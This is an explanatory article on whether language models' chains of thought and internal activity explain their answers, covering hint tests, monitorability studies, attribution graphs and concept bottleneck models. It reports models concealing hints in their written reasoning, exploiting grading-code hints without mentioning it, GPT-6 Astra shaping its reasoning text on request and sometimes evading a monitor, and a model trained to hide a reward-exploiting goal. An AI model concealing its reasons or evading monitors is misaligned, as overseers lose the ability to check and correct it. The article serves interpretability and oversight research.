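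### Why the text need not be the reason

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it processes everything written so far, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. But the model also processes the question again. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the two steps as

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c).$$

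The model $M$ first samples a chain of thought $c$ given the prompt $x$, then samples the answer $\hat{y}$ given both $x$ and $c$. The answer can therefore depend on something in the prompt that $c$ never mentions. In the extreme case, the answer doesn't depend on $c$ at all, and $c$ is only a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

Barez and colleagues require four things of a faithful chain of thought. Changing a step should be able to change the answer, the answer should come from the steps rather than from some other cause, the text should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be valid. They concede that validity is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

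They also point out that some failures do more harm than others. The worst is a text that gives false reasons for a choice, which they call actively misleading. In a milder case, a model calculates a triangle's third side as 16 cm and later uses the correct 13 without comment. The written reasoning is wrong, but a reader can spot the unexplained change without access to the model. A model can also rely partly on a memorized shortcut that it doesn't mention. The text is then incomplete rather than false, and a reader can't detect the omission from the text alone.

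### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the main test for such omissions. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The chains of thought contained other reasons for choosing B and never mentioned the order.

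The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, though written by a critic of this literature, explains that if the question affected the answer only through the text, prompts that led to the same text would get the same answer. Here the answers depended on a feature that did not appear in any of the texts. However, the texts were only roughly the same, because a text that argues for B differs from one that argues for C.

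In the version most researchers now use, the model answers a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a different answer. The researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and calculate the share of those chains of thought that mention the hint. Switches that happen by chance can distort this rate. If a hint causes 20 switches, all acknowledged, and the model makes 5 more by chance without mentioning the hint, the measured rate is 80 per cent instead of 100.

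Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. There were six kinds of hint:

- an opinion, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)";
- an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer;
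- a visual pattern that marks one option;
- metadata attached to the question that contains the answer;
- the code of a grading program that accepts only one answer;
- a message that offers the answer through unauthorized access.

Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate completeness. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made models mention hints only slightly more often before the improvement levelled off. In another experiment, training made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

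Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each kind of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models mentioned consistency hints (35.5 per cent) and opinion hints (53.9 per cent) least often, although Young had expected this of metadata and grading code.

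These figures also depend on the method used to decide what counts as a mention. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and two of the methods agreed on opinion hints barely more often than chance. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a customer who sees only the answer learns less than the developer does. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working.

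*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two opposite questions and changed its argument to support it. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Other tests change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting mistakes, replacing the text with meaningless filler, and paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same after any of the first three changes, the model probably did not need the text. An answer that changes after paraphrasing suggests that the model was using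 something other than the text's meaning.

Lanham and colleagues compared models from one family with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, and found that the 13-billion model depended on its written reasoning the most. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether this pattern holds for other models. Its title refers to a problem with measuring this dependence. A capable model may answer correctly without the written reasoning because the question is easy for it, so the measure partly reflects ability.

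Jia and Mu's *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) studied the effect of difficulty directly. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, had answered correctly in several steps. They corrupted one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7 or asserting that a wrong option was clearly right. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there.

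| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the model's answer depends on the written reasoning for hard questions but not for easy ones. In the table, only the school mathematics contained altered numbers and operations, so the effect of difficulty is mixed with that of the kind of error. To separate them, Jia and Mu also swapped the kinds of error. Errors in words then led to a wrong answer in 6.5 per cent of cases on the school mathematics, while altered numbers did so in 64.5 per cent on a multistep arithmetic task from the hard set. Difficulty clearly matters, and the kind of error seems to matter too, since before the swap errors in words had caused a wrong answer at most 24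 per cent of the time on the same arithmetic task.

A low rate of changed answers can mean either that the model ignored the text or that it found the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to separate these cases. Depending on its instructions, that model classified anywhere from 4 to 89 per cent of the continuations that still reached the right answer as having ignored the error. A high rate shows that the text affects the answer, but *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that such tests cannot guarantee that the text contains all the relevant computation.

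### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava think the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A chain of thought condenses a large parallel computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. When they ran the test on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the hint-driven answers came with a chain of thought that did not mention the hint. They then replaced each of those chains of thought with three dots. More than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one, so the chain of thought was contributing to those answers even though it left out the hint.

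They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one chain in 16 would mention it reached nearly 90 per cent for one model. But a user normally reads only one chain, and its chance of mentioning the hint could be much lower. If each chain had a 13 per cent chance, at least one in 16 would mention the hint about 89 per cent of the time. For hints in metadata or visual marks, sampling more chains made little difference.

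Their strongest evidence concerns how a hint affects the answer. A hint can change what the model writes, and the writing can then change the answer, even if the model never mentions the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write only arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. Every step in the text would have affected the answer, but a reader still could not tell why the model had argued for B, which is the kind of thing a refused loan applicant would want to know.

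### When a model cannot answer without writing

METR, an organization that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, published a different reply in August 2025, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. It points out that the hints METR took from Anthropic's tests were simple enough for models to use without writing anything, so there was no reason to expect the written reasoning to mention them. But planning a complicated deception may take more steps than a model can manage without writing some of them down.

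To test this, METR gave three models hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers. It chose problems that the model had failed all ten times, so a correct answer meant the model had used the accompanying clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to an email in which the reader had to solve a brainteaser and add 4. For each clue, METR estimated the probability that the model assigned to the right reading without a chain of thought. It counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if that probability was 1 per cent or less.

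In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. Under a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even when the clues were complex. Most of the improvement therefore came from models showing their working, and a model could meet the looser standard by showing the right calculation while giving a false reason for doing it.

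METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read each problem, chain of thought and answer, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that did not. Even for clues that needed no written reasoning, it caught 99 per cent on average. The task probably helped, because the answer to a very hard problem stands out when the text contains no real solution. The false alarms would matter in practice. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the judge would wrongly flag about 38 runs for every run that used one.

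METR's result and the low rates in the hint tests are compatible because a chain of thought can be useful evidence about a model without fully explaining it. A complete explanation has to include every important cause, and omitting one may mislead the person it concerns, whereas evidence only has to make some conclusion more likely. An investigator can therefore learn a lot about whether a model cheated from a text that omits half of what happened. Barez and colleagues accept this, and recommend that people keep using chains of thought for monitoring while testing any claim that the text explains the model.

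Given this distinction, METR's result is little reassurance about biases that take no planning, such as a bias against applicants with certain names or towards option B. These biases act like the simplest hints, which models most often leave out of their written reasoning. To detect a bias against certain names, it would be better to change the name and run the model again than to read its reasoning.

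### What OpenAI measured on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. In the first, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions. The third concerns a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests.

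The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. The monitor that saw only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most text lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often wrote almost nothing, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts. But two sets of tasks still showed a gap at longer lengths. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, while the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Turpin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023.

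Of the other monitors, the one that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra, partly because Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often. The one that saw everything generally did worse. The monitoring model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be better at interpreting text in its own style, and this could explain some of the difference.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis from the same month, tried to estimate how long a task would take a human if Astra could complete it half the time without a chain of thought. Its rough guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra scored so well on many of the tests that the raw data gave 2.5 hours. The guess depends on adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assuming Astra would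 fail them all, which lowers the figure to about 19 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

If these figures are even roughly right, METR's argument is weaker for newer models, because fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning. The argument still holds for tasks that do, but a clue that counted as hard in 2025 might now need no written steps.

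OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought on request. It gave them ordinary test questions and added an instruction, such as writing the reasoning in lower case or avoiding certain words. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. When asked to identify a historical official while thinking about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, which had no bearing on the question, and then gave the right answer. A chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer if the model can write it to order. OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes avoided detection when told to do so.

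Astra's lower monitorability does not mean that it behaves worse. In simulated coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 Astra runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relies partly on chains of thought, which have become less reliable evidence. OpenAI says that if later models show similar declines, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

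### Asking a model about itself

A user can also ask a model how sure it is, what influenced it or how it worked something out. Some of these self-reports are accurate. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Researchers can check such predictions by marking the answers. Accurate predictions do not prove that the model has access to its own internal state, because anyone who knew which questions are usually hard could also predict fairly well. A fair test would compare the model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions from the same information.

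Testers can check a model's report of what influenced its decision by changing that factor. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that builds a new prompt from the factors the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If a model says it refused an applicant because of her high credit use, the tester lowers that figure and asks again. A true report can fail this test if the applicant has another problem that is also enough for a refusal. The paper also proposes using such checks as a training objective. This training might make the reports more accurate, or it might change the model's behaviour to fit the reports.

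A model's reports about its method are harder to check, because different methods can produce the same answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding two numbers by carrying digits, but researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had partly used another method. Its answers were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the discrepancy.

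## Language models explained from their internal activity

Researchers could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku had misdescribed how it added numbers because they had access to the values that each layer passes to the next. Anyone with a model's weights can record these values, but a large model produces a huge number of them for every word, and none are labeled. One early attempt to use them as explanations relied on a small, convenient subset, the attention weights.

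### The debate over attention weights

A language model keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, and every layer updates these vectors. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. When it updates a token, it gives each available token $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1, and computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$. If a model that rates film reviews gives the word "brilliant" a weight of 0.9, it is tempting to conclude that "brilliant" made the rating positive.

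In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words mattered to a model's prediction, using a range of language tasks. The weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They also found very different sets of weights that left the prediction practically unchanged.

For example, suppose the vectors for "brilliant" and "moving" would each add 2 to the review's score if given all the weight. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 2, and swapping them gives the same total. The two words are interchangeable here, as the inputs to OR were, so the weights do not show what would happen if one of the words were missing. A word can also have a large weight but contribute almost nothing because its vector is close to zero.

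Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search had cut the weights off from the parameters that compute them. The alternative weights might be ones that no trained model would produce. They proposed four other tests:

- give every word the same weight and see whether accuracy falls;
- retrain the model from different random starting points and see how much the weights vary anyway;
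- pass the learned weights to a simpler network and see whether they help it;
- train a whole model to make the same predictions with different weights.

Disagreement with gradients is also weak evidence against attention, since gradients have faults of their own, such as saturation.

Neither side of the debate over using attention weights as explanations won outright. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites a review that found the answer depends heavily on the task. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and isolate a part of the weights that has a causal role in tasks where context matters. The debate did establish that a large weight alone is not evidence that a word influenced the model's output, so anyone using attention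 as an explanation has to test it on the model and task in question.

Attention weights are even harder to interpret in today's language models. The 2019 experiments mostly used networks with a single attention layer, while a current model has dozens, each with many separate sets of attention weights. By the later layers, the vector at the position of the word "Dallas" also contains information from the words around it, so a large weight on that position may reflect those words rather than "Dallas" itself.

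### Rewriting internal activity as features

Attention weights show where information moves in a model but not what that information is. To find out, researchers have to interpret the model's internal vectors. Doing this one neuron at a time works poorly because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

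A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It turns the activity $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f.$$

Training adjusts the matrices to make the error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ small while penalizing active features. Some versions instead keep only the 32 or so largest features and set the rest to zero.

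Take a layer with two neurons that has to represent three concepts, say Texas, basketball and rhyme. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \bigl(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\bigr), \qquad d_3 = \bigl(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\bigr).$$

If only Texas is present, with strength 2, the activity is (2, 0). The encoder multiplies it by each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves Texas at 2, and the decoder rebuilds the activity exactly. If Texas and basketball are both present with strength 1, the encoder gets ½, ½ and −1. The positive numbers correspond to the right concepts, but the rebuilt activity is only half as strong as the original. The method relies on few concepts being present at once, and some error remains otherwise.

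The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and writes a label. These labels can be wrong even for simple addition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in *Circuit Tracing* for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They had mistaken it for a feature that means "the sum ends in 5" when they looked only at the sample texts.

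### From features to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder goes further by imitating a step of the computation. It reads the input to a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part that processes each token separately, and predicts the MLP's output using a few active features. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a cross-layer version in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

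$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the features that read from layer $\ell'$. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, an analyst can trace how the model chose one token of its output.

1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
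2. Add an error node wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's true output, and hold the attention weights fixed at the values the model used. The substitute model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ that it affects. The arrow's strength is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of $s$ times the weight of its connection to $t$.
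4. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten.
5. Group similar features by hand and name the groups.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

As in a scorecard, the contributions in the resulting attribution graph add up exactly. The steps between features are linear once attention is fixed, so the values on the arrows into a feature sum to its input without averaging over orders. The last step matters because exact addition within the substitute model does not prove that the original model uses the same mechanism.

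In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a graph of interactions between internal features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". They then suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one.

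### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The addition example is the clearest comparison between a traced mechanism and a model's own account. When a user asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph instead shows two parallel paths.

One path works with rough sizes. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path works only with final digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that acts like an entry in a memorized table, and that feature activates "the sum ends in 5". Together the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without any carrying.

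When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The size of the answer stayed about right and the final digit changed, as the graph implies. The 8 looked like the result of adding 9 to itself. Suppressing the 9 should then have given 92, from adding 6 to itself, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. The experiment supports the division into two paths, but that division does not predict every answer.

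The same table-like feature was also active outside sums. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, so the year was 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 helped produce the 5. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is stronger evidence than another sum would be, because the citation doesn't look like arithmetic.

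Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were correct, and it learned explanations by imitating the ones people write.

### How far interventions confirm a graph

Interventions are the main evidence that these graphs describe the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72 on the small 18-layer model they used to develop the method. This is much better than the agreement between many attribution methods, and it measures agreement with the model rather than with another method.

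Some of the confirmations are weaker than they look. An intervention applies up to a chosen layer and keeps everything before that layer fixed, so direct effects within this range automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output. They also usually changed whole groups of features and used the layer where the effect was largest. Some interventions had to be unnaturally strong. To turn a request for an opposite into a request for a synonym, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual level, which puts the model in a state it might never reach by itself.

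The researchers also made the same small change in the substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over more layers the differences compounded, especially in the size of the effects. A graph may therefore correctly show which group of features affects which, but be inaccurate about how much.

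### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say even these cover a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The quarter is a rough estimate based on their own judgment of what was satisfying, so another team might reach a different figure.

One reason for failure is error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one graph from the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and 39 per cent to error nodes. Tracing works less well on unusual prompts. When a user scrambled the letters of a request for malicious software, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace what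 had set off the refusal.

Without these corrections, each layer's errors passed to the next, and the substitute using the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model matched the original model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. This test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident.

The graph also leaves attention unexplained. It takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved between words but not why. When the model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, it answered "B", and the graph traced this to a feature that marks the text after "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. Researchers debated in 2019 whether attention weights explain a prediction, but in cases like this one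 the weights themselves need to be explained.

The graph also omits inactive features, although the model's answer can depend on their being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are active by default, and the name of a famous person switches them off. An analyst explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to know about these features, which are not in the graph. The researchers found these features by comparing his name with an invented one, Michael Batkin.

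The features can also be narrower than the concepts people want. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger dictionaries reduce the error nodes but tend to split concepts further, so the analyst must group more features by hand.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to understand a successful graph, not counting the interventions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph covers one output token, so at two hours per graph, tracing every token of a 300-token reply would take 600 hours.

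### Tests on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had tested so many small areas that some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI, in which methods find plausible explanations in networks with random weights. These methods include saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and techniques for finding circuits.

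The paper describes a demonstration in which researchers randomized the weights of BERT, an older language model, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activity had a statistically significant correlation with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this with some success. The correlations repeat the error in the dead salmon study, because one test in twenty passes at the usual threshold by chance. The probe probably succeeded because even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn which words occur in positive reviews. It would be wrong to conclude from either result that the network had identified the sentiment.

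In the original experiment, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained sparse autoencoders on the normal Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word occurred. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. They tested the labels by asking the same language model to use them to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones.

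In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. The gap between random and trained networks was clearer for the smallest models than for the largest.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference between random and trained networks that the scores missed. Features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words, in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A random network still gives "Dallas" much the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word, and the label "Dallas" is correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the usual scores than against sparse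 autoencoders. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers also run every analysis on randomized copies of the network. If training made no difference, the chance of a finding being stronger in the trained network than in all of 19 random copies would be at most 1 in 20. The paper calls this a low bar because it does not address the deeper problem that a network can have several routes that are each enough to produce an answer, just as either input to an OR gate is enough to turn it on. Switching off a route the model was using may then change nothing, and two researchers can find different circuits that both seem to explain the same behaviour.

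### Attribution methods applied to features

One alternative to tracing a whole graph is to treat the features as inputs and apply SHAP to them. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to rank the features. Then they steered the model by raising one feature at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

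The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering for the 116 retained features. Importance compares only their sizes, while direction also takes their signs into account. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41* |
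| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, small neural network | 0.28* | −0.05 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features mattered, but not whether they pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the small neural network, SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much more (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with steering, so an analyst who took their agreement as evidence that they were right would have been misled.

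The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. For the linear classifier, each feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activity in 2,000 test reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign depends largely on chance. The classifier's weights do not have this problem, and they predicted direction best. On single reviews, where the averages do not cancel out, SHAP's correlation with direction among active features was positive, but only 0.14 for the linear classifier. SHAP was also explaining the classifiers, while the steering acted on GPT-2, so a score could be right for the classifier but wrong for GPT-2.

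Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported another comparison unfavourable to sparse autoencoders in March 2025. It trained some classifiers to detect harmful requests from sparse-autoencoder features and others to detect them directly from the model's internal activity. The second group, which were simple linear probes, did better, particularly on kinds of request that were not in the training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

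Developers have good reason to use a probe to detect something they can already name. Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler tools may be enough to test a hypothesis, but they think coming up with one is often the hard part. For example, they had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose its rhymes at the end of a line, but their graph of the model's internal activity showed features for "rabbit" before the line began. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

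### Audits and current coverage

These tools can also check a chain of thought against what the model does internally. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal features included the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The evidence for backward reasoning is stronger because the researchers could see it in the graph, whereas the missing calculation might be hidden in the error nodes.

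Anthropic has tried a similar approach in an audit. Its researchers trained a version of Claude with the hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score its answers during training. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but features for those biases were active in every conversation with a user. The method succeeded on a planted fault, but the audit does not show how often it would find a fault that nobody had planted.

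Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing is only slightly reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the method would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.

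People outside Anthropic can now try circuit tracing too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and the interpretability company Goodfire has applied the method to a simple mechanism that researchers already understood.

The coverage figures date from March 2025 and describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. An analyst had about a one in four chance of getting a partial but useful account of how it chose a single token after a short prompt. That share may not hold for a much larger model such as GPT-6 Astra. Reasoning models may also write thousands of words before they answer, and Anthropic says its method would have to improve to handle text that long.

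## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to be explainable

Tracing a language model's internal activity is slow and often fails, partly because ordinary training doesn't reward activity that people can read. Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, adds such a reward. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, co-wrote the 2018 study that tested saliency maps on randomized networks, according to Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*. The company announced its language model in February in *Steerling-8B* (2026), and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe how it works in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Rudin advised lenders to use models that are interpretable by design, and the project applies that advice to a language model with eight billion parameters.

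### Why post-hoc methods have no guarantee

Madsen and colleagues attribute the failures of post-hoc methods to ordinary training, which rewards a language model only for predicting text. This training does not require the model to represent ideas in separable units, respond sensibly when a word is missing, or write reasoning that matches its computation, yet each explanation method relies on one of these. Probes and sparse autoencoders can therefore find patterns in a model's activity that the model does not use in its computation. The paper cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests.

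This argument shows that post-hoc methods lack a guarantee, not that they fail. Some post-hoc findings have passed tests by intervention, such as the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which nobody trained the model to have.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Steerling-8B descends from the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first converts an input $x$ into scores $c$ for concepts that people have named, and then predicts the answer $y$ from those scores alone:

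$$x \to c \to y.$$

For example, a network might grade arthritis in a knee X-ray by first estimating whether the joint is narrowed and whether there are bone spurs, then calculating the grade from those estimates. If the second step is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much each estimate contributed to the grade. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as the grade, and training penalizes errors in both.

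Concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem called concept leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues studied in 2021. Suppose two images show equally narrowed knee joints, but one also has a hospital tag that is common among severe cases. The network could score "narrowed joint" at 0.92 without the tag and 0.97 with it. If that concept has a weight of 40, the tag adds 2 points to the grade. The explanation's arithmetic is exact, but it attributes those points to the joint instead of the tag.

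Koh and colleagues could prevent the second step from exploiting such differences by training it on the true labels instead of the network's scores. No list of named concepts covers everything in a text, so Ismail and colleagues' 2024 version for generative models added concepts without labels, and Steerling-8B does the same.

### Building the concept library

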